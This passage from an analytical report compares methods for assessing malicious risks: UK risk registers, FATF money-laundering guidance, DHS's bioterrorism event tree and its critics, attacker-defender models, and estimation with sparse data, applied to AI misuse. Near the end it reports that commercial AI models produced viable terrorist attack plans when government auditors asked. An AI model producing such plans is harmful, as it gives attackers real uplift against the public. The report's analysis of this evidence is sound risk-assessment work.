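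The Academy found that confidence in likelihood estimates was highest for risks with a long and reliable record, and limited for malicious risks because circumstances change fast. It also warned that relying on one scenario can hide the total risk. Suppose there are ten ways to attack a power grid, each with an independent 1% chance of happening. The chance of at least one attack is almost 10%, but a register that describes only one of them will show 1%.

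After the Academy made 13 recommendations, the government separated chronic from acute risks and added scenarios where the consequences or the necessary plans would differ substantially. It now updates risks when the evidence changes rather than every two years. In 2019 it estimated the likelihood of every risk over the next year, and it later introduced two-year and five-year periods.

The Academy's most radical proposal was to plot impact against preparedness instead of likelihood. Departments would assess how bad an attack could be and how ready the country was, without guessing how often it would happen. This is attractive for malicious risks, where likelihood is the weakest part of the evidence. But without likelihood, planners have little basis for prioritising a plausible attack over a barely conceivable one if both would be equally harmful and the country is equally unprepared for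 them. The Academy accepted that likelihood remains useful for natural hazards, and for emergencies where the country can't expand its response quickly. The 2026 register still uses likelihood and impact.

Lord Arbuthnot told the House of Lords (2023) that officials had ranked a pandemic among the gravest risks but expected influenza, and that the advice was that a coronavirus pandemic might kill up to 100 people. About 211,000 had died by the time of the debate. On the current scale, 100 deaths would score 3 for impact. The officials were right to take pandemics seriously, but they underestimated the consequences of a type they had not planned for. They made this mistake even though the director of the unit responsible for the assessment had said that other governments regarded it as a gold standard.

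The House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee, chaired by Arbuthnot, published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* in 2021. The committee called the UK's system "deficient and too inflexible", according to UK Parliament's *Pandemic has exposed UK is vulnerable to variety of extreme risks*, and criticised its secrecy. It wanted less effort spent on forecasting individual risks and more on general preparedness, which would help in emergencies nobody had predicted.

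Ministers agreed with the spirit of the report in the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022). In January 2023, during the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), the minister Baroness Neville-Rolfe said the government had accepted nearly all the recommendations at least in part. She also said outsiders had challenged the new classified assessment much more than before, and she promised a more detailed public register. The government has since replaced its influenza-based pandemic scenario with one based on an unknown pathogen. Outside experts can now question more of the assumptions, but most of the evidence about attackers remains secret, so malicious risks still get less public scrutiny than natural ones.

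### Following the money

Money laundering requires a different kind of assessment, because criminals do it continually and try to leave no trace. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards for preventing it, updated its *Money Laundering National Risk Assessment Guidance* in August 2025. The guidance draws on experience from more than 90 countries, and the update took account of revised standards on matching controls to risk and new guidance on financial inclusion. FATF doesn't require countries to produce a national assessment or use a particular format.

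A country assessing its money laundering risk first secures political support, decides what the assessment is for and brings together the agencies that hold the data. It then analyses the threats, which include the crimes that produce the money, the people who launder it and the routes they use. FATF's *Money Laundering National Risk Assessment Toolkit* suggests estimating the proceeds of each crime and checking how often that crime appears in laundering investigations. Analysts also separate money that stays in the country from money that arrives, leaves or passes through.

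Vulnerabilities are the weaknesses that launderers exploit, such as companies that conceal their owners, cryptocurrency services and businesses that operate outside the official economy. Analysts match each weakness to the methods criminals use, so that a government can deal with one risky product without burdening a whole industry.

Consequences include social harm as well as money. In FATF's comparison, countries tended to rank drug trafficking as a higher threat than its estimated proceeds would suggest, and fraud as a lower one. FATF thinks this may be justified, given the damage drugs do to individuals and societies. But it wants each country to use consistent criteria, since otherwise an official could move any crime up the list by emphasising a different kind of harm.

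Money-laundering assessors commonly distinguish inherent risk, before any mitigation, from residual risk, which remains afterwards. Suppose criminals would launder £500 million a year through estate agents if nobody checked customers, and that checks prevent 80% of it. The inherent risk is £500 million and the residual risk is £100 million. Suppose also that criminals launder £100 million a year through art dealers, who make no checks. The two trades have the same residual risk, but abolishing checks by estate agents would allow another £400 million of laundering a year, while introducing checks by art dealers might prevent some of the existing £100 million.

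The British register gives each malicious scenario one likelihood score, which already reflects the target's defences. A minister could therefore see a low score and be tempted to cut the defences that keep it low. The Royal Academy of Engineering asked departments to state any mitigation they had assumed when estimating impact, which would help with impact estimates but not with likelihood scores.

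After the assessment, countries apply stronger controls to higher risks and simpler ones to lower risks. They also share the findings and improve the process for next time.

### What each method does when data are missing

Money-laundering assessments depend heavily on past cases, but police files contain only those the police noticed. When FATF examined 40 national assessments, 16 showed detailed knowledge of both simple and complex schemes, 14 mostly described simple ones, and ten had no examples of complex laundering, possibly because those countries had never identified any. A separate review of 59 countries found that investigations and prosecutions mostly concerned simple schemes or criminals laundering their own money, although complex schemes do the most harm. A large collection of cases can therefore give a country false confidence if it leaves out the most capable criminals.

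Assessors using the British method can score a risk without past cases by drawing on intelligence about attackers and knowledge of a target's weaknesses. This makes the method better suited to unprecedented attacks. But the scores are hard to check, because a period without attacks is only weak evidence that an estimate was too high.

When evidence is thin, British risk owners rely more on expert judgement and show the uncertainty around the score. Under the earlier internal guide, officials put a risk "under review", outside the scored assessment, if there was too little evidence to assess it or if its impact was too small. Anyone who saw only the finished matrix therefore could not tell whether officials had judged a missing risk minor or did not understand it.

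FATF encourages countries to name emerging risks even when they have little information about their scale or frequency. It considers a finding of insufficient data useful because the government can then plan to collect more. This works for money laundering because investigators can gather new cases every year. A department responsible for preventing a mass-casualty attack can't wait for cases to accumulate, so it needs a provisional estimate now, along with a plain statement of how little evidence supports it.

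## Can threat, vulnerability and consequence be multiplied when attackers adapt?

British officials arrive at a provisional estimate by weighing the evidence about attackers and targets and settling on a single likelihood. American agencies have often preferred to multiply the measures of threat, vulnerability and consequence:

Expected harm = P(attack) × P(success, given an attack) × average harm, given success

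Multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence is mathematically correct if each factor is estimated given the ones before it. The dispute is about how analysts use the formula. They often estimate the factors separately, which is safe only if the factors don't vary together. They then use the product to decide what to defend, which can mislead them if attackers adapt to the new defences.

### When the factors vary together

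*Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) lists several faults in the formula as American agencies applied it to infrastructure. One is that the formula does not adjust for correlations between the factors, which can reverse a risk ranking.

In an invented example, attackers are as likely to strike a football stadium as a railway station. The stadium holds a match every other day. On match days the crowds make it easier to slip past the guards, and a successful attack would kill far more people.

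| Target | Chance of success | Deaths if successful | Expected deaths per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station, any day | 50% | 120 | 60 |
| Stadium, match day | 90% | 190 | 171 |
| Stadium, other days | 10% | 10 | 1 |

An analyst who multiplies the stadium's average chance of success (50%) by its average death toll (100) gets 50 expected deaths per attack, and ranks the stadium below the station. But if attackers choose their day at random, the true figure is 86, the average of 171 on match days and 1 on other days, and the stadium should rank first. The analyst averaged the death toll over all days instead of over successful attacks. Nine out of ten successful attacks would happen on match days, so the average toll of a successful attack is 172, and multiplying that by the 50% chance of success gives 86.

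Attackers have no reason to choose their day at random, and one who waited for a match would succeed 90% of the time. Brown and Cox (2011) pointed out in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that the chance that an attack succeeds depends on how patient the attacker is. An engineer therefore can't measure it by inspecting the stadium.

Cox also warned against adding up the results for separate targets. Suppose a city has two electricity substations and can run on either one alone. An analyst who assesses each substation separately finds that losing that one would cause no blackout. The two risks add up to zero, although an attack on both would black out the whole city.

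The formula works better for natural hazards than for attackers who adapt. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) illustrates vulnerability with the flood defences of New Orleans. During Hurricane Katrina the water overtopped some of them, and others collapsed early because the soil underneath was weaker than engineers had expected. The weak soil had no effect on where the hurricane struck, whereas a human attacker might have targeted it. An earlier study from the same institution, the National Research Council's *The Critical Contribution of Risk Analysis to Risk Management* (2008), makes a similar contrast with earthquakes. Strengthening a building doesn't make an earthquake less likely, but it may well lead terrorists to choose a weaker target.

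### A tree with 17 stages

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) applied the multiplying approach on a large scale in its 2006 Bioterrorism Risk Assessment. A presidential directive had called for an assessment every two years to guide spending on biodefence. DHS ranked 28 biological agents by expected deaths, using a method engineers had developed for nuclear reactor accidents.

The method uses an event tree, a diagram that starts from one event and branches at each step into the things that might happen next. Each branch has a probability, which may depend on the earlier branches, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that scenario. Suppose a group has a 40% chance of choosing a certain target, then a 50% chance of avoiding arrest, then a 20% chance of making its attack work. The chance of the whole scenario is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 4%. The tree splits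 threat and vulnerability into smaller steps that may be easier to judge.

DHS's tree had 17 stages, according to the National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006*. At five, the authorities might intercept or detect the attack. The other 12 were the attackers' decisions, such as how often to try and which target to choose, but DHS treated them as chance events too.

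Experts, most of them from the contractor Battelle Memorial Institute, supplied thousands of probabilities, with some indication of how uncertain each one was. A computer drew a value for each probability, solved the tree, and repeated this 500 times for every agent. If the attackers used a given agent, a typical path through the tree had a probability of around one in ten billion and ended in tens of thousands of deaths or more. Nobody could confirm or refute a probability that small from the record of past attacks.

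DHS then divided every result by the total for all 28 agents, so that the average risks added up to 1, and left the total out of its report. Readers could see each agent's share of the risk, but not whether the total was ten deaths a year or ten thousand. If three agents had expected annual deaths of 600, 300 and 100, their shares would be 60%, 30% and 10%, and would stay the same if all three figures were cut to a third. The National Research Council imagined the country achieving such a threefold reduction with cheap alarms and rapid quarantine, and noted that none of the published results would change.

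### The verdict and the reply

DHS commissioned a review from the National Research Council, which advised in 2008 that nobody should base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected its faults. The reviewing committee's most basic objection was that experts supplied the probabilities of attackers' decisions as inputs. It thought the analysis should calculate them from what attackers want and can do. If scientists discovered that an agent was far deadlier than they had believed, DHS's estimate of the deaths would rise, but its estimate of the chance that terrorists would choose that agent would stay the same.

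The committee also found mistakes in the mathematics. If attackers succeed once and then have a 90% chance of getting away with each further attack, the expected number of attacks is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 10. DHS's formula gave 1.25, and its attempted correction gave 91.

The committee also asked for a simpler tree, with single probabilities instead of distributions and no stage for the frequency of attacks. It accepted that nobody could predict absolute risk precisely, but thought officials needed some sense of its magnitude. Leaving out the frequency makes that harder to provide, because an analyst can estimate how many people an attack would kill but not how many deaths to expect in a year. The analyst therefore can't compare the risk with that of a flood or check it against an annual risk threshold.

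DHS (2008) wrote a long rebuttal to a draft of the review. It admitted one mathematical mistake, in the formula for repeated attacks, but said this did not affect the results because they showed only relative risk. That is an awkward defence, since the mistake was harmless only because DHS had withheld the absolute figures the committee wanted. DHS said that its White House customers had asked for relative risk, and that removing the normalisation would take the "push of a button".

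It also complained that the committee had reviewed the wrong epidemic model, one proposed for the 2008 assessment. A simpler scoring method that DHS ran in parallel had confirmed 75–80% of the ranking. This suggests that the ranking did not depend entirely on the tree, although there was no record of attacks to check either method against.

The committee was right that the distributions made no difference to the expected number of deaths. One expert may be sure that a probability is 10%, while another thinks it could be anywhere from 1% to 19%. If the second expert's average is also 10%, the expected deaths are the same. But DHS was also right that officials who saw only averages might take a ranking from 1 to 28 as settled.

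The 2008 version of the assessment corrected the formula for repeated attacks and added indirect economic losses, environmental damage and harm to agriculture. DHS revised its calculation of relative risk, but the results still had no units, so readers couldn't tell how large the risks were. DHS planned to start exploring models of attackers' decisions in the 2009 financial year. In its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report*, it promised to adopt credible, substantiated recommendations in later editions.

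### An attacker who can test first

In 2011, Cox and Gerald Brown, an operations researcher who had sat on the committee, continued the argument. In their main example, an attacker can carry out only one attack, A or B, and cares only about success. Everyone initially agrees that A has a 30% chance of succeeding and B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can protect one target heavily, cutting deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, cutting deaths at either to 200,000.

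A conventional analyst expects the attacker to choose B, which is more likely to succeed, and therefore defends only B. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. The attacker then goes ahead with B in the 60% of cases where it would work, and in the other 40% tries A, which succeeds 30% of the time.

- Defending only B saves 0.6 × 900,000 lives on average, or 540,000.
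- Splitting the defence saves 0.6 × 800,000 lives from attacks on B and 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 from attacks on A, or 576,000 altogether.

The analyst correctly estimated the chances of success from what the defender knew, but wrongly assumed that the attacker would know no more than the defender when choosing.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker can learn. Suppose research could only move B's chance of success to 40% or 80%, and A's to 25% or 35%. The attacker would choose B whatever the findings, and defending only B would be correct. At the other extreme, the attacker might be able to test both fully, and might prefer A if both would work. There would then be a 30% chance of an attack on A, a 42% chance of an attack on B and a 28% chance of no attack. The expected deaths in the following table come from Brown and Cox's figures:

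| Defence | Attacker can't test | Attacker can test B | Attacker can test both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 | 612,000 |
| Only B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 | 342,000 |
| Both, lightly | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

By Brown and Cox's numbers, the chance of a *successful* attack rises from 60% if the attacker can't test anything to 72% if the attacker can test both, because a well-informed attacker doesn't waste the attempt. Yet they describe the case in which the attacker can test both as the one with the lowest risk, because an attack is no longer certain. People who misuse AI models can often test easily too, for instance by trying the same request on several models before deciding which to rely on.

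Publishing an analysis can also change what attackers do. Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who reads the ranking might avoid the top two, because the defenders will be ready, and the bottom two, because they probably won't work. The attacker then chooses the third, and the attacks the experts thought most likely never happen. A less confident attacker might copy whichever attack the defenders rate most likely to succeed, so even a random ranking would come true.

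### The case for expert probabilities

Brown and Cox were responding to a 2010 paper by Barry Ezell and colleagues, one of whom, Steve Bennett, had managed the DHS assessment. Ezell and colleagues regarded expected consequences as a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. They held that every probability, whether about a terrorist or a reactor valve, depends on what the assessor currently knows, so terrorism doesn't need a different kind of probability.

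Ezell later added that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know when they estimate the chance of an attack. DHS had made much the same argument in 2008, saying that its analysts had discussed terrorists' objectives and decisions before giving their estimates, and that they had some intelligence about what terrorists actually did.

This is a fair answer to the charge that DHS had treated terrorists like the weather. An analyst who suspected that the attacker could test B would not put the chance of an attack on B at 100%. The defender still needs a probability to make the decision. Suppose the attacker can test either B or nothing, and the defender doesn't know which. On the figures in the table, splitting the defence is better if the chance that the attacker can test B is above 62.5%, and defending only B is better if it is lower.

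Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts cannot take account of facts they don't have. They also cited Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting as evidence that expert probabilities for such events are slightly less useful than random guesses. If that were true of every expert estimate, it would undermine their own example too, because somebody has to estimate the 30%, the 60% and the effect of each defence. The objection is stronger against estimates of what attackers will decide than against estimates of whether an attack would work, which engineers and scientists can partly test.

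Ezell also objected that toy examples don't prove that the alternatives would work on real problems. Brown and Cox answered that a single counterexample disproves a general claim. They are right about the logic, but a counterexample shows only that the formula can mislead, and gives little evidence of how often it does in practice.

Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Brown had helped to design one of the committee's alternatives, and the committee's chair had designed another. Ezell and his co-author Detlof von Winterfeldt had polled experts and reviewed the literature for DHS's rebuttal. DHS concluded from their work that using expert probabilities for terrorists' decisions was at best reasonable and at worst scientifically debatable.

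### Modelling the attacker's choice

An attacker-defender model calculates the attacker's decision. The version in the National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* has three steps. The defender invests in protection that is too large to hide. The attacker sees it and chooses the attack that will now do the most damage. The defender then limits the damage with the resources already in place. A computer searches for the investment that minimizes the damage from the attacker's best option.

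Brown and Cox's figures can illustrate the first two steps if the attacker now wants to kill as many people as possible, can see the defences and can't test anything. If the defender protects only B, an attack on B would kill 60,000 people on average and an attack on A would kill 300,000, so the attacker switches to A. If the defender protects only A, an attack on B would kill 600,000 on average. If the defender protects both lightly, the attacker still does best by attacking B, but the expected deaths fall to 120,000. The defender should therefore split the defence, even though this attacker has no private information.

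The National Research Council committee offered two other models. One keeps the event tree but replaces each chance event on the attackers' side with a choice of whatever does the most damage. The other uses game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices. It solves the problem many times with randomly varied consequences to see how often each option is best, which helps analysts notice a threat that comes a close second. The committee also recommended red teaming, in which people play the attackers. Red teams can find weaknesses that planners have missed, but they can't show how to divide a budget. The committee conceded that each of its three models might be inadequate alone.

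DHS objected that such models overestimate the attacker. The US government had spent a decade building models of biological attacks and still couldn't always predict the consequences, so a terrorist group was unlikely to know which early choices would kill the most people. A realistic model would need to include what the attackers believe would happen, and intelligence agencies know even less about that than about what attackers do.

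The committee answered that a cautious defender should plan for the worst. If attackers have other aims, or misjudge which attack would do the most damage, fewer people will die than the model predicts. The model's result is therefore best read as an upper limit on the expected harm from an attack, provided that the other inputs are right, and not as a forecast. A government that spends heavily on defences against perfect planners will have less to spend on stopping the crude attacks that real groups are more likely to attempt.

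Brown and Cox recommended a robust choice, one that holds up reasonably well across all the attack probabilities that the known facts allow. The defender lists those probabilities and picks the defence with the least bad worst case. In the table of expected deaths, that means splitting the defence, which has a worst case of 144,000 deaths, compared with 342,000 for defending only B. But splitting the defence leads to an extra 60,000 expected deaths if the attacker couldn't test anything, so a defender with good evidence that testing is impossible would be right not to split it.

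A robust choice doesn't require any record of how often attacks happen, which is a great advantage when there have been none. But it depends heavily on which possibilities the defender includes, and a defender who includes every conceivable attack will spread the budget very thinly. It also doesn't estimate annual risk, so a minister or an AI developer can't use it to judge whether a danger is large enough to justify any spending.

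### Comparing risks and allocating defences

Some of these objections matter whenever an assessor compares risks, and others only when somebody uses the comparison to allocate defences. Brown and Cox's invented record of more than 2,000 past attacks shows the difference:

| Attackers | Successful A attacks | Successful B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
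| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B is the easier attack for both groups. A's overall success rate is about four times B's only because the elite attackers have nearly always chosen A. The totals accurately summarise the past, and they give a reasonable forecast for next year if nobody changes their behaviour, but a defender who relies on them alone to decide spending will be badly misled. If the defender strengthens the defences against A and all 1,100 of its attackers switch to B, they would succeed about 919 times instead of 505, at the success rates in the table. A long record of cases does not prevent this error if it leaves out what the attackers know.

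When analysts compare risks, the main problems with multiplying are factors that vary together, unclear definitions and hidden totals. Analysts can address all three and still multiply if they ask for the average harm of a *successful* attack, state what kind of attacker they have in mind, and publish results in deaths or dollars. They can't fully correct for what they don't know about attackers' plans, but they can widen their uncertainty ranges to allow for it.

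Allocating defences raises two further problems, displacement and overlap. Displacement occurs when attackers switch from A to B, and overlap occurs when two measures would prevent the same harm. *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) showed that working down a priority list may not produce the best set of measures when their benefits are correlated. Suppose one measure would save 100 lives, another would save 90 of the same lives, and a third would save 60 different people. A government that can afford two measures would save 100 lives by working down the list, but 160 by choosing the first and third. The National Research Council gave a related warning about DHS's ranking. One cheap measure might work against several agents, but officials following the list would have no reason to consider it if none of those agents ranked near the top.

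An assessor can still use the three-factor formula to choose defences, but has to re-estimate all three factors for each option, counting attacks that would move elsewhere. Suppose criminals commit 1,000 successful frauds a year with the help of one AI model, and its developer finds a safeguard that would stop them all from using it. If 700 of those frauds would go ahead anyway with a rival's model, the safeguard prevents only 300, although the developer will record a fall of 1,000.

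## What can be estimated when past cases are few or missing?

An assessor needs numbers to estimate threat, vulnerability and consequence afresh for each option. Fraud investigators can take many of these numbers from case files. For an attack that has never happened, the assessor has to use other evidence, and the less of it there is, the more the estimates depend on judgement.

Touzet and colleagues, who reviewed methods from fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, divide risk modelling into two tasks. Scenario building traces the steps from a source of danger to the harm, and risk estimation assigns a likelihood and a severity to those steps. They think an assessor needs scenarios for a complete picture and estimates to decide which risk to reduce first. The table lists six methods, from the most reliant on past cases to the least.

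| Method | What goes in | What comes out | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event frequency | A count of past events and the period it covers | A rate per year | Conditions change |
| Fitted loss distribution | The size of each past loss | The chance of exceeding any given loss | The record has too few extreme losses |
| Reference class | Past events of a similar kind | A starting frequency | Another reasonable class gives a different answer |
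| Causal model | Evidence about each step of an attack | A probability for the whole attack | Analysts miss a step, or a link between steps |
| Structured expert elicitation | Experts' judgements | Probabilities and ranges | Experts share the same mistake |
| Scenario exercise | Knowledge of the subject and imagination | Descriptions of possible attacks | Vivid stories crowd out likelier ones |

### Counting events and measuring losses

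A frequency is the number of events divided by the years of observation. If a type of fraud succeeded 100 times in five years, the estimate is 20 a year, with a 95% range of about 16 to 24. Four serious attacks in 50 years would give 0.08 a year, with a range of about 0.02 to 0.2, so the top of the range is roughly nine times the bottom.

Both calculations assume that events are independent and that the rate stays constant. Touzet and colleagues use phishing to show how these assumptions can fail. Attackers learn from their first 100 failures, so the 101st attempt is more likely to succeed than one would estimate from those failures.

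To estimate total losses, an analyst also needs to know how large each loss is likely to be. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, start from a simple model that insurers use:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z₍N(t)₎

Here N(t) is the number of events up to time t, each Z is the loss from one event, and X(t) is the total loss. The analyst uses the count to estimate how often events occur, and fits a curve to past losses to describe how large the next one might be.

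A curve fitted to past losses is least reliable for the largest ones. Suppose an analyst has records of 25 cyberattacks that each cost more than $1 million, and fits a power law, a curve often used when a few losses are far larger than the rest. Under this curve, the chance that a loss is more than *k* million dollars is 1/*k*ᵃ, and the analyst estimates *a* from the records. If the best estimate is 1.5, the 95% range is about 0.9 to 2.1. Across that range, the estimated share of losses above $1 billion varies by a factor of about 4,000, from one in 500 at 0.9 to one in two million at 2.1.

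A longer record would narrow the range of estimates, but only for the kinds of event it already contains. Carpenter and colleagues use the term "Lucretius problem" for inferring future risks only from past experience. They think the problem is especially serious for frontier AI because some possible harms have never happened and no one has thought of them.

### What fifty quiet years can show

Suppose nobody has carried out a certain kind of attack in 50 years. Few people would conclude that the risk is zero. If attacks occur at random at a constant rate of *r* a year, the chance of 50 years without one is e^(−50r), which equals 5% when *r* is about 3/50, or 6% a year. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no attacks in 50 years would be below 5%, so 6% a year is the 95% upper bound. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the bound is about three divided by the number of years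 or trials.

An assessor who needs a single best estimate rather than a bound must add something to the data. In Bayesian statistics, this is a prior, a statement of how plausible each possible rate seemed beforehand. The Jeffreys prior, a common choice for analysts who want to assume as little as possible, works here like adding half an event to the record. With no events in 50 years, the average estimate is then 0.5/50, or 1% a year.

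Now suppose that AI changed conditions so much two years ago that the previous 48 years are irrelevant.

| Estimate | All 50 years count | Only the last two years count |
|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0 | 0 |
| Average with a Jeffreys prior | 0.01 a year | 0.25 a year |
| 95% upper bound | 0.06 a year | 1.5 a year |

An upper bound of 1.5 attacks a year is almost useless, since nobody suspected that attacks were that common. The Jeffreys average has risen 25-fold only because the analyst discarded data. There have been no attacks, and the analyst has learned nothing new about attackers.

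One compromise is to count each of the earlier years as a tenth of a year. The record then totals 6.8 years, which gives a bound of 44% a year and a Jeffreys average of about 7%. But choosing a tenth requires a judgement about how much AI has changed, which the assessment was meant to estimate.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how much the choice of prior matters when the count is zero. In its example, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent, a substance used in medical scans, and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, which is 12 times the known risk from the old agent. Other standard priors meant to assume very little give much lower bounds. A prior that assumes the new agent is probably about as risky as the old one gives an average estimate of 0.022% and an upper bound of 0.11%.

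One recommendation is that analysts be candid rather than conservative, using everything they know and reporting the full range. This is good advice for estimating uplift, because a deliberately high estimate of the baseline risk without AI can make AI's contribution look too small. Suppose an assessor puts the risk with AI at 7% a year. AI seems to add one percentage point if the baseline is the 6% upper bound, but six if it is the 1% average.

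### Borrowing from similar events

Engineers have the same difficulty with equipment that has never failed. *Zero-Failure Data* (Atwood, 2014) describes three methods: calculating a pessimistic bound, using data from similar equipment, or studying the system's parts separately. For AI misuse, the counterpart of similar equipment is a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to supply a starting frequency.

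It is hard to decide which past cases count as similar. Consider a hypothetical 50-year record of 40 attempted attacks with unconventional weapons, of which five killed somebody and none killed more than 50 people. An analyst who wants the frequency of attacks that kill more than 50 could start from all attempts (0.8 a year), from fatal attacks (0.1 a year) or from the exact event, which has never happened (0.01 a year with a Jeffreys prior). The broadest class has the most data but is the least relevant. The analyst can adjust for this by estimating what share of attempts become fatal and what share of fatal attacks kill more than 50 people.

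A recent and frightening case can also distort the choice. In October 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The letters greatly influenced President Bush and his war cabinet, according to CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal published at West Point. Yet terrorists in the following years only experimented with crude weapons that killed few people, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future*. The officials' fears may still have been reasonable, because two decades without a large attack are only weak evidence about so rare an event.

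The same article argues that AI and synthetic biology may make this reassuring record out of date, partly because the warnings now come from AI industry leaders instead of politicians. That is weak evidence, because company leaders also have an interest in making their products seem powerful. Evidence that attackers can now do things they couldn't do before would be much stronger.

The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* groups generative AI with a different set of cases, earlier technologies used by terrorists. Television let them show spectacular attacks to a mass audience, and digital networks gave them global reach. An assessor who started from these examples would expect AI to change how groups organise and publicise themselves, and would need separate evidence to predict a higher death toll.

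Analysts can borrow the shape of a distribution from another field, as well as a frequency. Touzet and colleagues describe a proposal to use such "lookalike distributions" where data on AI are scarce. For example, ransomware losses might stand in for losses from attacks that AI agents carry out on their own. The substitution would fail if the agents could attack thousands of companies at once, because the largest losses would then be far larger than any in the ransomware data.

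### Building an estimate from parts

An unprecedented attack may consist of steps that have each happened many times. For example, criminals send phishing messages every day, and police regularly arrest people who are planning violence. A causal model combines evidence about such steps into an estimate for the whole attack.

Unlike DHS's event tree, which worked forwards from an attacker's first decision, a fault tree starts with the harm and works backwards to show which combinations of earlier events would be enough to cause it. If a blackout requires attackers to get into a control system and operators to miss the intrusion, the analyst multiplies the probability that attackers get in by the probability that operators then miss the intrusion. The smallest sufficient combinations are worth examining first, because they are the most direct routes to the harm.

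*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of precise probabilities when there is no useful historical record. An expert who can't choose between 0.2% and 0.4% may still be confident that the probability lies between 0.1% and 1%. To estimate the probability of a harmful scenario, the paper multiplies the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that the misuse causes harm.

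The uncertainty grows with every multiplication. If each of three bands spans a factor of ten, the product spans a factor of 1,000. That range may be too wide, since the true values are unlikely to lie all at the top of their bands or all at the bottom. A Monte Carlo simulation, which draws values at random many times, as DHS did with its tree, accounts for this. If the three errors are independent and spread evenly across each order of magnitude, 90% of the products fall in a range that spans a factor of about 46. But if one overcautious expert supplied all three bands, the errors aren't independent and the wider range is more appropriate.

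Success at different steps can also be correlated because it depends on the attacker's skill. Suppose an attack has three steps, and attackers on average have a 10% chance of completing each. Multiplying these chances gives a 0.1% chance of completing all three. But suppose one attacker in ten is highly skilled and has an 82% chance at each step, while everyone else has a 2% chance. The average at each step is still 10%, but the average chance of completing all three is about 5.5%, or 55 times as high, because attackers who complete one step usually complete the others.

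A Bayesian network can represent this as a diagram in which the attacker's skill is one variable, each step is another, and arrows show which probabilities depend on which. The analyst can then change one number and see how the overall success rate changes. If AI raised less skilled attackers' chance of success at each step from 2% to 20%, their chance of completing the attack would rise a thousandfold, from 0.0008% to 0.8%. The overall success rate would rise only from 5.5% to 6.2%, because skilled attackers would still account for most successes.

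Touzet and colleagues value these networks partly because they make assumptions explicit, so others can check them. They also warn that the arrows are strong assumptions that are difficult to validate. Omitting a step that attackers must complete makes the estimate too high, while omitting a whole attack route makes it too low. Running more simulations will not reveal either mistake.

### Learning from near misses and tests

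Assessors can revise an estimate before any disaster occurs by tracking near misses, such as plots that police foil at a late stage, and precursors, which are steps that normally come before a serious attack. Both happen more often than disasters, so a change in their frequency is easier to notice.

Suppose police have foiled one serious plot of a certain kind every ten years. An assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that AI has raised this to one every two years, and an 80% chance that nothing has changed. Police then foil two plots in two years. The chance of this is 18.4% at the higher rate and 1.64% at the old one. Bayes' rule multiplies the original odds by the ratio of these chances:

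(0.20 / 0.80) × (0.184 / 0.0164) ≈ 2.8

Odds of 2.8 to 1 mean the assessor should now put the chance that AI has raised the rate at 74%. The expected number of foiled plots rises from 0.18 to about 0.4 a year. If one attack succeeds for every 20 that police foil, the expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.009 to about 0.02 a year. Two years with no foiled plots would have cut the chance that AI has raised the rate from 20% to 10%.

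The result depends on how well the police find plots. If they have become twice as good at it, both hypotheses predict twice as many foiled plots, and the same two cases raise the chance only to 56%. The result also depends on which plots count as serious, and an assessor who decides this after reading about the arrests can get almost any total.

Tests of a model can also update an estimate, but usually only one part of it. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported on 18 November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked. This is good evidence that the safeguards had gaps, but it doesn't show how many people will try to use such plans or how much the plans add to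 what attackers could do without AI.

The article also reports interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, an armed group in Nigeria, who said they had used frontier models since 2023 to make their operations more effective. Their accounts are evidence about whether violent groups adopt these tools, which tests can't show. But they are the recollections of former members of a single group, and there is no comparison to show how many more people the group killed because it used the models. In a causal model, the accounts should raise the estimate for adoption a good deal and the estimate for mass-casualty attacks much less.

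### Asking experts in a structured way

When there are no data for a step, someone has to estimate the number. Structured expert elicitation is a set procedure for collecting probabilities and ranges from experts and combining them. Researchers have used such procedures to forecast biological risks, and some have replaced the experts with AI models.

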